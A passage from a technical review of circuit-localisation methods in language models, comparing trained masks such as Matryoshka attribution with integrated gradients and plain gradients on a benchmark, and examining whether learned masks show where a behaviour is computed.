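With all gates at 1, the slopes for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the redundant heads, A and B, look irrelevant. Along the path, the slope for A is 1 until $t$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5 for both A and B, and 0.4 for C. The weighting $t(1-t)$, rescaled to average 1, gives the same scores.

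Integrated gradients therefore rank A and B above C, which is still not the best order, because once A is in place, B adds nothing and C adds 0.4. The method can't detect this because A and B are always equally open along its path.

Later training steps can, because the scores have separated and the model is no longer on that path. Suppose A is slightly ahead of B. With a budget of 2, the gates of A and B add up to more than 1, so opening B further has no effect and C gains on B. With a budget of 1, A and B both gain on C, but A gains more. A's lead over B grows until the order is A, C, B.

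| Ranking | Strength with one component | With two | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the full model: C, A, B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients: A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Trained ranking: A, C, B | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If A and B were exact copies, they would receive identical updates and stay tied, but real heads always differ a little. The trained ranking is the best of the three for building circuits. But it ranks B last even though B can do everything A can, so a low rank doesn't show that a component is irrelevant.

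Something like this may explain why methods differ on head 9.6, one of the three name movers in GPT-2 small. Matryoshka attribution and the older masks rank it highly on the indirect-object task, whereas integrated gradients and interventions on one component at a time rank it among the lowest. Across the tasks they compared, though, Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods differed from the trained ranking mainly in where they placed MLPs rather than heads.

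### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 to compare localisation methods on the same models and data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's rules and reports on a competition that used it. The circuit part covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks are the indirect-object task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the prompt, and an easy and a harder set of school science questions. It includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75 per cent of that task correctly, which leaves 12 pairs of model and task.

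A method submits either one score per component or connection, or nine separate masks that keep from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the network. If it submits scores, the benchmark builds the nine circuits itself by taking the highest-ranked parts. Everything outside a circuit takes its value from a counterfactual prompt. Faithfulness is then

$$f=\frac{d_{\text{circuit}}-d_{\text{empty}}}{d_{\text{full}}-d_{\text{empty}}},$$

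where $d$ is the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the counterfactual's. It is 0 when the whole network is ablated and 1 for the full model. The main score, called CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Final scores come from hidden test data.

In September 2026, Matryoshka attribution over connections ranked first on the public leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every pair, by 46 to 343 per cent.

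The method's lead is much smaller when it ranks whole heads and MLPs. On the validation data, it averaged 2.06, compared with 1.48 for a sigmoid mask with a falling temperature, 1.35 for a hard concrete mask and 1.32 for the best gradient method. Retraining with different random seeds barely changed the overall average, but individual results varied more. For example, on the harder science questions, the headline run scored 2.99, while three runs averaged 2.50.

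The comparison with the older masks is not quite fair, because each was trained for one size but judged at all of them. Arora and colleagues therefore trained those masks at several sizes and used the most suitable one at each point of the curve. This narrowed Matryoshka attribution's average lead on the test data from 0.59 to 0.21 over the sigmoid mask and from 0.44 to 0.21 over the hard concrete mask. Training the set of masks took about 50 times as much computation as training one ranking, since each mask took 3,000 steps and the ranking took 500. For heads and MLPs, the trained ranking's main advantage over a full set of masks is therefore that it takes less computation to train.

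### What the area score rewards

A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. An average CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit differences, measured relative to the fully ablated model, were on average 5.6 times as large as the full model's. The circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does, probably because the ranking leaves out components that oppose that answer.

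Comparing two training losses confirms that high scores come largely from this exaggeration. Arora and colleagues ranked heads and MLPs on ten tasks. When they trained for a large logit difference, the average CPR was 1.67. It fell to 0.98, almost exactly the score for perfect reproduction, when they instead trained the masked model to match the full model's predictions. A researcher who wants to explain the model as it is has good reason to prefer the second ranking, although it would do badly on the leaderboard.

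The benchmark has another score for how well a method can reproduce a model, the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, where lower is better. Arad and colleagues report that one gradient method was already within 0.03 of perfect on the indirect-object task in all four models. It did worse elsewhere, scoring 0.30 and 0.37 for Llama on the two sets of science questions. The leaderboard's large gaps in CPR therefore don't mean equally large gaps in how well a method can reproduce a model.

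CPR also depends little on small circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits containing 50 to 100 per cent of the network, and less than a hundredth comes from those containing under 1 per cent. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness must reach 1 once all components are restored.

Arora and colleagues introduce a measure called compactness to address both problems. It counts how often the circuit scores the original answer above the counterfactual one, so a wider margin between the two doesn't increase the count. It then averages over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1 to 1 per cent as much weight as the range from 10 to 100 per cent. However, a component that narrows the gap between the answers gets no credit unless it changes which one scores higher.

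Integrated gradients do far better by this measure. The table compares rankings of connections on the benchmark's validation data with rankings of individual MLP neurons in Llama on eight additional tasks, four on subject-verb agreement and four on arithmetic. Each neuron has a separate score at each token position.

| Method | CPR, connections | Compactness, connections | CPR, neurons | Compactness, neurons |
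|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, all budgets equally likely | 6.59 | 0.83 | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, mostly small budgets | 6.29 | 0.92 | 3.90 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.61 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Hard concrete mask, one size | 2.53 | 0.56 | 2.85 | 0.19 |

With equally likely budgets, Matryoshka attribution has about four times the CPR of integrated gradients but lower compactness on both sets. Favouring small budgets closes most of the compactness gap for connections and gives Matryoshka attribution a slight lead for neurons, but it considerably lowers CPR for the neurons. For heads and MLPs, the two methods are almost level, at 0.48 and 0.47. For finding a short list of components that produces the right answer, training is little better than a good gradient method.

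When a single hard concrete mask is used as a ranking, it does better than integrated gradients on CPR but much worse on compactness. Its compactness is worse because training did not reward any particular order among the components it selected.

A ranking also depends on what the experimenter does with the top components. The default training keeps them and replaces the rest. Arora and colleagues also trained rankings by replacing the top components with counterfactual values and rewarding the counterfactual answer. Each ranking did best on the test it was trained for, so components that preserve a behaviour well are not necessarily the best ones for changing it. The same training works for gates on weights, where it ranks weight changes by how much they contribute to a change in behaviour.

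### How far plain gradients go

A single gradient is cheaper still, and recent evidence from neurons is encouraging. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, published in November, score each MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B by

$$\left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\,\right|,$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation at the last token and $\hat y$ is the model's most likely next token. This is the size of the gate gradient in the full model, with zero as the reference value. Like Michel and colleagues, they take the absolute value on each prompt before averaging.

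To check the score, they used neurons in layer 18 that an earlier study had linked to arithmetic. With 256 prompts of each type, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition (61 per cent), 20 of 26 for questions about hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays (93 per cent). Forty neurons picked at random from the layer's 14,336 would include, on average, less than 0.1 known neurons per prompt type.

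The test was easier than a full search because the experimenters already knew which layer to look in. For each list, 20 to 27 of the top 40 neurons were not on it, and it is unclear whether those are false positives or neurons the earlier study missed. That study had found directions in the model's activations that encode the answer, then selected neurons whose outputs align with those directions. The result is therefore agreement between two methods, though they differ enough for the agreement to be informative.

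Arora and colleagues looked for the same neurons with trained rankings, and the result depended on a constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each update by the recent gradient size plus this constant, and a larger value keeps tiny and large effects from getting equal updates. With the usual value of $10^{-8}$, both the rankings and the older masks recovered the known neurons no better than chance, so a trained mask over thousands of neurons can fail at something that a simple gradient does well. With a value of 0.01, or with plain gradient descent, Matryoshka attribution matched or beat integrated gradients.

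Single gradients do less well on their benchmark. For subject-verb agreement neurons, an activation-times-gradient score had an average compactness of 0.62, not far below the 0.68 of integrated gradients. For arithmetic neurons the gap was wider, at 0.34 against 0.52. The gradient can therefore find many of the right arithmetic neurons and still order them poorly, or mix them with others that are less useful for building a circuit. The two gradient scores differ, though, because the benchmark version uses counterfactual reference values and keeps the sign.

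Shilov and colleagues found groups of redundant neurons using gradients taken in the full model, even though redundancy should be a particular weakness of such gradients. One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". They removed the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except for four that were among the highest-scoring on more than 20 per cent of all prompts. The KL divergence from the full model's prediction was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, at most 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed.

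Testing the six neurons one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. The search probably found them anyway partly because it keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, however small their scores, and groups neurons that appear together on many prompts. Real neurons are also seldom perfectly interchangeable, so their gradients rarely vanish completely, unlike those in the toy models.

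The search covered ten million prompts. Gradients make this possible because they give each prompt its own scores, whereas Matryoshka attribution learns one ranking for a whole dataset, and someone must choose the behaviour first. For a single known behaviour, gradients save much less computation. The arithmetic check used 256 prompts of each type, with one backward pass per prompt, while ranking a model's heads and MLPs took 500 passes and ranking neurons took 5,000.

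Shilov and colleagues used the gradients only to propose groups, which they then tested by ablation on new prompts. Groups of up to 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of those prompts. In a smaller comparison of ways to score neurons, the product of activation and gradient gave 9.9 per cent coverage, compared with 6.3 for the gradient alone, 2.7 for the activation alone and 2.9 for randomly reshuffled groups. Activation was therefore no better than random grouping by itself, but it improved the gradient score considerably.

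Gradients can also provide the starting values for trained gates, as when one team in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe used integrated gradients to initialise edge pruning. On the indirect-object task, this gave GPT-2 small a CPR of 2.37, compared with 1.85 for the gradient scores alone. Qwen's CPR rose only from 1.63 to 1.71 on the same task and did not improve on multiple-choice questions.

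## Whether a learned mask shows where a behaviour is computed

The argument for treating a trained mask as a map has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The mask changes or preserves the behaviour on inputs outside its training data.
2. It does so by using computation that the model already performs.
3. No very different mask does as well.
4. Therefore, the marked components compute the behaviour.

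Stoehr and colleagues write that an effective intervention may be necessary to support a claim about where a behaviour is computed, but is not sufficient, because interventions elsewhere in the model may work equally well.

### Unseen inputs and unseen interventions

If the correct name comes first in every training prompt for the indirect-object task, a mask that keeps only a head that copies whichever name comes first will get every prompt right. New names in the same sentence will not expose the problem, because the correct name still comes first. The held-out prompts have to vary features that should not affect the answer, such as the order of the names.

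The more trained parameters an intervention has, the more easily it can fit accidents of this kind. Stoehr and colleagues compared interventions and found that those that worked best on the training prompts tended to disturb other tokens more on the test prompts, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting.

A second check is to compare the learned mask with random masks of the same size, because a large enough mask will preserve most behaviours whatever it contains. *S^3martCirc* (2026), a method for finding circuits, uses randomly chosen components as its lower bound. A fairer baseline also matches the number of components in each layer, as Huang's ablation controls did. Even this baseline is easy to beat, since almost any sensible search does better than chance.

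The test also has to apply exactly the mask that training produced. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that most studies of circuits keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including those the search rejected. In their experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The reference value also affects the result. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports several checks because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of search methods.

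A stricter test uses interventions that were not used to make the map. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, give each component a score for a single input and predict the effect of removing a set of components by adding up their scores. In a small image classifier with 2,306 filters, they fitted the scores for one image by removing a random tenth of the filters 50,000 times. For new random sets of the same size, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.75. The correlation was 0.52 for scores from removing one filter at a time and 0.24 for a gradient score.

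The same test could be applied to a trained mask. If its gates measure importance, removing a set of components with a high total gate value should do more damage than removing a set with a low one. But random sets seldom expose redundancy. When a tenth of the components are removed at random, any given pair is removed together only about 1 per cent of the time, so the gate values can predict the effects of most random ablations well without showing that two heads can replace each other.

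### Masks that create a behaviour

Training a mask may create the behaviour it is meant to locate, so a mask can work on every new input and still show nothing about how the model normally behaves. The clearest demonstrations of this use untrained networks.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze small image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained only a mask that kept or deleted each weight. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a random network gets about 10 per cent right, and applying a random mask does not help. A trained mask raised accuracy to 95.3 per cent, compared with 97.7 per cent for the same network with trained weights. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the corresponding figures were 65.4 and 75.4 per cent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is a form of training. Deleting a weight moves it to zero, and the masks that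 worked best tended to delete weights that ordinary training would have moved towards zero.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. Inside a large network with random weights, they found a subnetwork that matched the accuracy of a smaller standard network with trained weights. They explain the result by counting. If a given subnetwork has a tiny chance $q$ of working well, and there are $S$ subnetworks, the chance that at least one works is roughly

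$$1-(1-q)^S.$$

However small $q$ is, this approaches 1 when $S$ is large enough.

These masks cannot have located digit recognition in the random network, because the network could not recognise digits before it was masked. Any mask over individual weights in a trained model could likewise create the behaviour instead of locating it.

Far fewer masks are possible over whole heads than over individual weights. The MNIST network has about 266,000 weights, which allow about $10^{80{,}000}$ masks, whereas the 144 heads of GPT-2 small allow about $2\times10^{43}$. If $q$ is $10^{-60}$, some mask over the weights is almost certain to work, but the chance that at least one mask over the heads works is about $2\times10^{-17}$. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula treats subnetworks as independent, which they are not, and soft gates can take more than two values. But they show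 why a mask with one number per head is very unlikely to produce a complex behaviour from random parts.

A mask may also put a trained head's existing computation to a new use. Suppose a head always promotes the repeated name in the indirect-object task, which lowers the logit difference by 1. If a signed scalar multiplies its output by −4, the head raises the difference by 4. This works on new sentences because the head reliably detects repetition, but the unmasked model uses that detection to support the wrong answer. A map of the behaviour could correctly label this head as sensitive to repetition, but not as a source of the right answer.

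Two controls help estimate how much of a behaviour a mask can create by itself. One is to train the mask on a copy of the model with random weights, as Cao, Sanh and Rush did with their subnetworks of BERT. The other is to train a mask of the same size towards a behaviour the model doesn't have, such as answering with whichever name comes later in the alphabet. If that mask succeeds just as well, success on the original task is weak evidence that the model already had the original behaviour.

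### Edits that work in the wrong place

Researchers often check a claim about where a behaviour is computed by changing the model there and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this practice on 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the model's normal activations at one place, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer.

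If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, editing should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

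These percentages probably make tracing look less informative than it is. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But an edit that works at almost every layer cannot confirm that a fact was stored in a particular one. Hase and colleagues also tried other variants, including erasing and strengthening facts, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation. They suggest that tracing shows where the model carries information, while editing shows where an intervention can best change the answer.

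Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated an earlier experiment that made the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding a vector to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 heads. The experiment selects the heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones. With vectors calculated from the heads' average activations, editing these heads worked much better than editing random ones ($p=1.6\times10^{-8}$).

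The difference almost disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets were often as effective as the selected heads, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone worked equally well, though none of the five had stood out in the original selection.

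The usual random baseline is therefore too weak if training has optimised the intervention only at the selected components. A better baseline for a soft mask would be to pick random heads, train gates on those heads alone, and measure how closely the result matches that of a mask trained over all heads.

A good defence of masks is that these edits have far more freedom than a gate. To edit a single head, Wang and Veitch train 128 numbers that determine what to add to the head's output and another 4,096 that set the strength of the addition. The strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit can supply information that the chosen head never had. A gate is a single number that can only rescale the head's existing output.

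Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, make a similar argument for testing locations by switching neurons off. They argue that this gives the experimenter so little freedom that it should delete a memorised text only if the experimenter has found the right neurons. Their random baseline supports this, since switching off a random 0.5 per cent of neurons lowered accuracy on memorised text by at most half a percentage point. The reply is strongest for a small number of gates between 0 and 1, and weaker for tens of thousands of neuron gates or for scalars that can reverse a component's output.

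### When different masks work equally well

A very different mask often does just as well, contrary to the argument's premise. The causal head gating results varied between seeds, and Chen and colleagues found two nearly separate sets of connections that each did the indirect-object task. How much this weakens the argument depends on why the masks differ.

If two heads both write the right name in an ordinary run, one mask may mark the first and another the second. In each case the marked head does compute the behaviour, but so does the unmarked one. If the second head is instead a dormant backup, a mask that marks it identifies a head that can write the name after the experimenter removes the first, but that contributes nothing in the intact model. The two cases are easy to confuse from a mask alone. An ordinary run makes them easier to distinguish, because an active head writes the name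 there and a dormant one doesn't.

Two masks may also include different optional parts of the same mechanism. This seems to have happened when Bayat Makou and colleagues found different copying circuits for rare and common words. They tested each circuit on the other group of words, and also swapped internal activations between rare-word and common-word prompts. The activations were interchangeable, as expected if one mechanism handles both.

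A failure to find separate mechanisms means little unless the test could have found them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a token from the prompt when given one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list when given another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules. In those models, the circuits differed in structure and in which rule they could carry out. For the copying task, the transfer test could reliably detect accuracy advantages as small as 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, but it might have missed smaller ones. The researchers did not train gates, so it is unclear whether learned masks would pass the same check.

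A more defensible premise is that any equally good mask marks either the same components or others that perform the same function in the intact model. This premise supports the weaker conclusion that the marked components are one place where the model computes the behaviour.

### Tests with a known answer

All of this would matter less if masks reliably found the right components in cases where those were known, but it is hard to identify them independently. *S^3martCirc* tests whether its method recovers circuits from earlier research, but those circuits came from other search methods, so a match shows agreement rather than correctness. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) make the same point about tests that use one attribution method to define the right answer for another.

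Models compiled from hand-written programs avoid this circularity, and Mondorf and colleagues' masks identified every correct neuron in such models. But this was an easy test, because the models were small and there was no reason to expect them to contain the redundancy that makes behaviour hard to locate in trained networks.

Chang and colleagues ran a harder test by planting text in real language models. They used 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model could reproduce the sentence. In GPT-2 XL, 0.1 per cent is about 300 neurons.

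They then froze the model and trained a gate for every neuron to preserve the planted sentence. One version, which they call slimming, used an L1 penalty, and another used hard concrete gates. They took the neurons with the highest gate scores in each layer as the predicted location of the sentence.

A second test used texts that the models had memorised during their original training, such as famous quotations, software licences and addresses. Nobody knows which neurons store these, so Chang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring neurons and measured how many tokens of the target text the model still predicted correctly, as well as the damage to other memorised texts. The table gives results for Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. Each method marked the same share of neurons as the experimenters had planted in the planting test, and 0.5 per cent of neurons in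 the deletion test.

| Method | Planted neurons found, 1% planted | Planted neurons found, 0.1% planted | Accuracy lost on target text | Accuracy lost on other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete mask | 34.3% | 48.5% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Slimming mask | 37.0% | 48.3% | 45.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Removing one neuron at a time | 10.6% | 16.5% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6% | 18.0% | 30.3 points | 2.1 points |
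| Size of activation | 7.8% | 21.6% | 25.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Random | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

The masks found far more of the planted neurons than the other methods did. When the experimenters planted 0.1 per cent of the neurons, the masks found almost 500 times as many as random guessing. Chang and colleagues think the masks did better because they consider many neurons together. The size of the advantage depended on the model. In GPT-2 small, the hard concrete mask found 56.4 per cent of the planted neurons, and removing one neuron at a time found 54.1 per cent. In GPT-2 XL, the mask found 47.5 per cent and the other method found 14.3 per cent.

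Even so, about half of the neurons that the masks marked in Pythia-2.8B were not planted ones, and the share was almost two thirds when 1 per cent of neurons were planted. Some of these may not be mistakes. A model reciting a sentence also needs neurons that help it produce ordinary English, and a mask trained to preserve the sentence should keep them. Chang and colleagues add that some of the planted neurons may contribute nothing to the recitation. A perfect method could therefore score well below 100 per cent, but the test can't show how far below.

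In the deletion test, the masks did the most damage to both the target text and other memorised texts. A method that erases more of the target will usually erase more of everything, so it is fairer to compare settings that damage the target about equally. Switching off the 0.1 per cent of neurons selected by the hard concrete mask led to losses of 29.0 points on the target and 3.7 on other texts. Switching off the 0.5 per cent selected by integrated gradients led to losses of 30.3 and 2.1 points. The mask needed only a fifth as many neurons, but those neurons were less specific to the target.

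Erasing one address from GPT-2 XL with the hard concrete mask also damaged other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the mask had picked the wrong neurons or whether the model uses the same ones for related texts. If the model does share neurons in this way, no method could find a set used for only one address.

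Boglioni and colleagues planted information at a finer level in models with one and seven billion weights. They took profiles of fictional people, including email addresses and phone numbers, from an existing dataset and divided them into groups. The training text about each group could change only a random 5 per cent of most of the model's weights. They then tested whether methods meant to make a model forget such details changed the weights in a way that revealed where the details were stored. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen weight that stored the details ranked above a randomly chosen weight that did not, so guessing gives 0.5.

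One method made the smaller model forget email addresses almost as well as a method that was given the locations of the weights to change. The first method's location score was 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the second, so it changed behaviour substantially while giving almost no information about location. Later training on other personal details also brought back more of the forgotten addresses after the first method than after the second.

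These forgetting methods could change weights freely, so their failure doesn't directly show that masks would fail too. This testbed would also be hard to use for scoring a mask over heads or neurons. The planted weights are scattered at random, so every head contains some of them, and no small set of heads would be the right answer.

### The head that only passes on a signal

Even a mask that finds every component a behaviour needs can leave open what each one does. Suppose head A works out which of two names is the right answer and writes this into the residual stream. Head B, in a later layer, reads A's signal and passes it on to the output. The behaviour needs both heads, so its strength is $m_Am_B$. With gates that rest at "removed", training minimises

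$$1-m_Am_B+0.1\,(m_A+m_B).$$

Exchanging the two gates leaves the formula unchanged. If both gates start at 1, they stay there, and no penalty strength would separate them. Ablation doesn't distinguish the heads either, because removing either one destroys the behaviour. Swapping in a head's output from another sentence doesn't distinguish them, because the answer changes whichever head is swapped.

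An experimenter could distinguish the heads by changing the sentence while holding A's output fixed. In the table, a plus means a head's output favours Mary, and a minus means it favours John.

| Sentence | A's output | B's output if it passes on A's signal | B's output if it works out the answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary comes first, John repeats | + | + | + |
| John comes first, Mary repeats | − | − | − |
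| John comes first, Mary repeats, with A's output held at + | + | + | − |

The possibilities for B differ only in the last row. If B still favours Mary there, it depends on A and not on the sentence. If it switches to John, it gets its information from somewhere other than A.

This would not yet prove that A computes the answer, because A might be passing on a signal from an earlier component. The experimenter would have to repeat the test on each component before A, holding its output fixed and measuring A's output. If no single component determines A's output, but one supplies the order of the names and another supplies which name repeats, then A is where the model combines the two.

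In a real model, B might get part of its signal from A and compute the rest itself, in which case its output in the last row would fall between the two predictions. The test also requires a guess about which intermediate facts the model uses, such as the order of the names, and a mask doesn't provide one.
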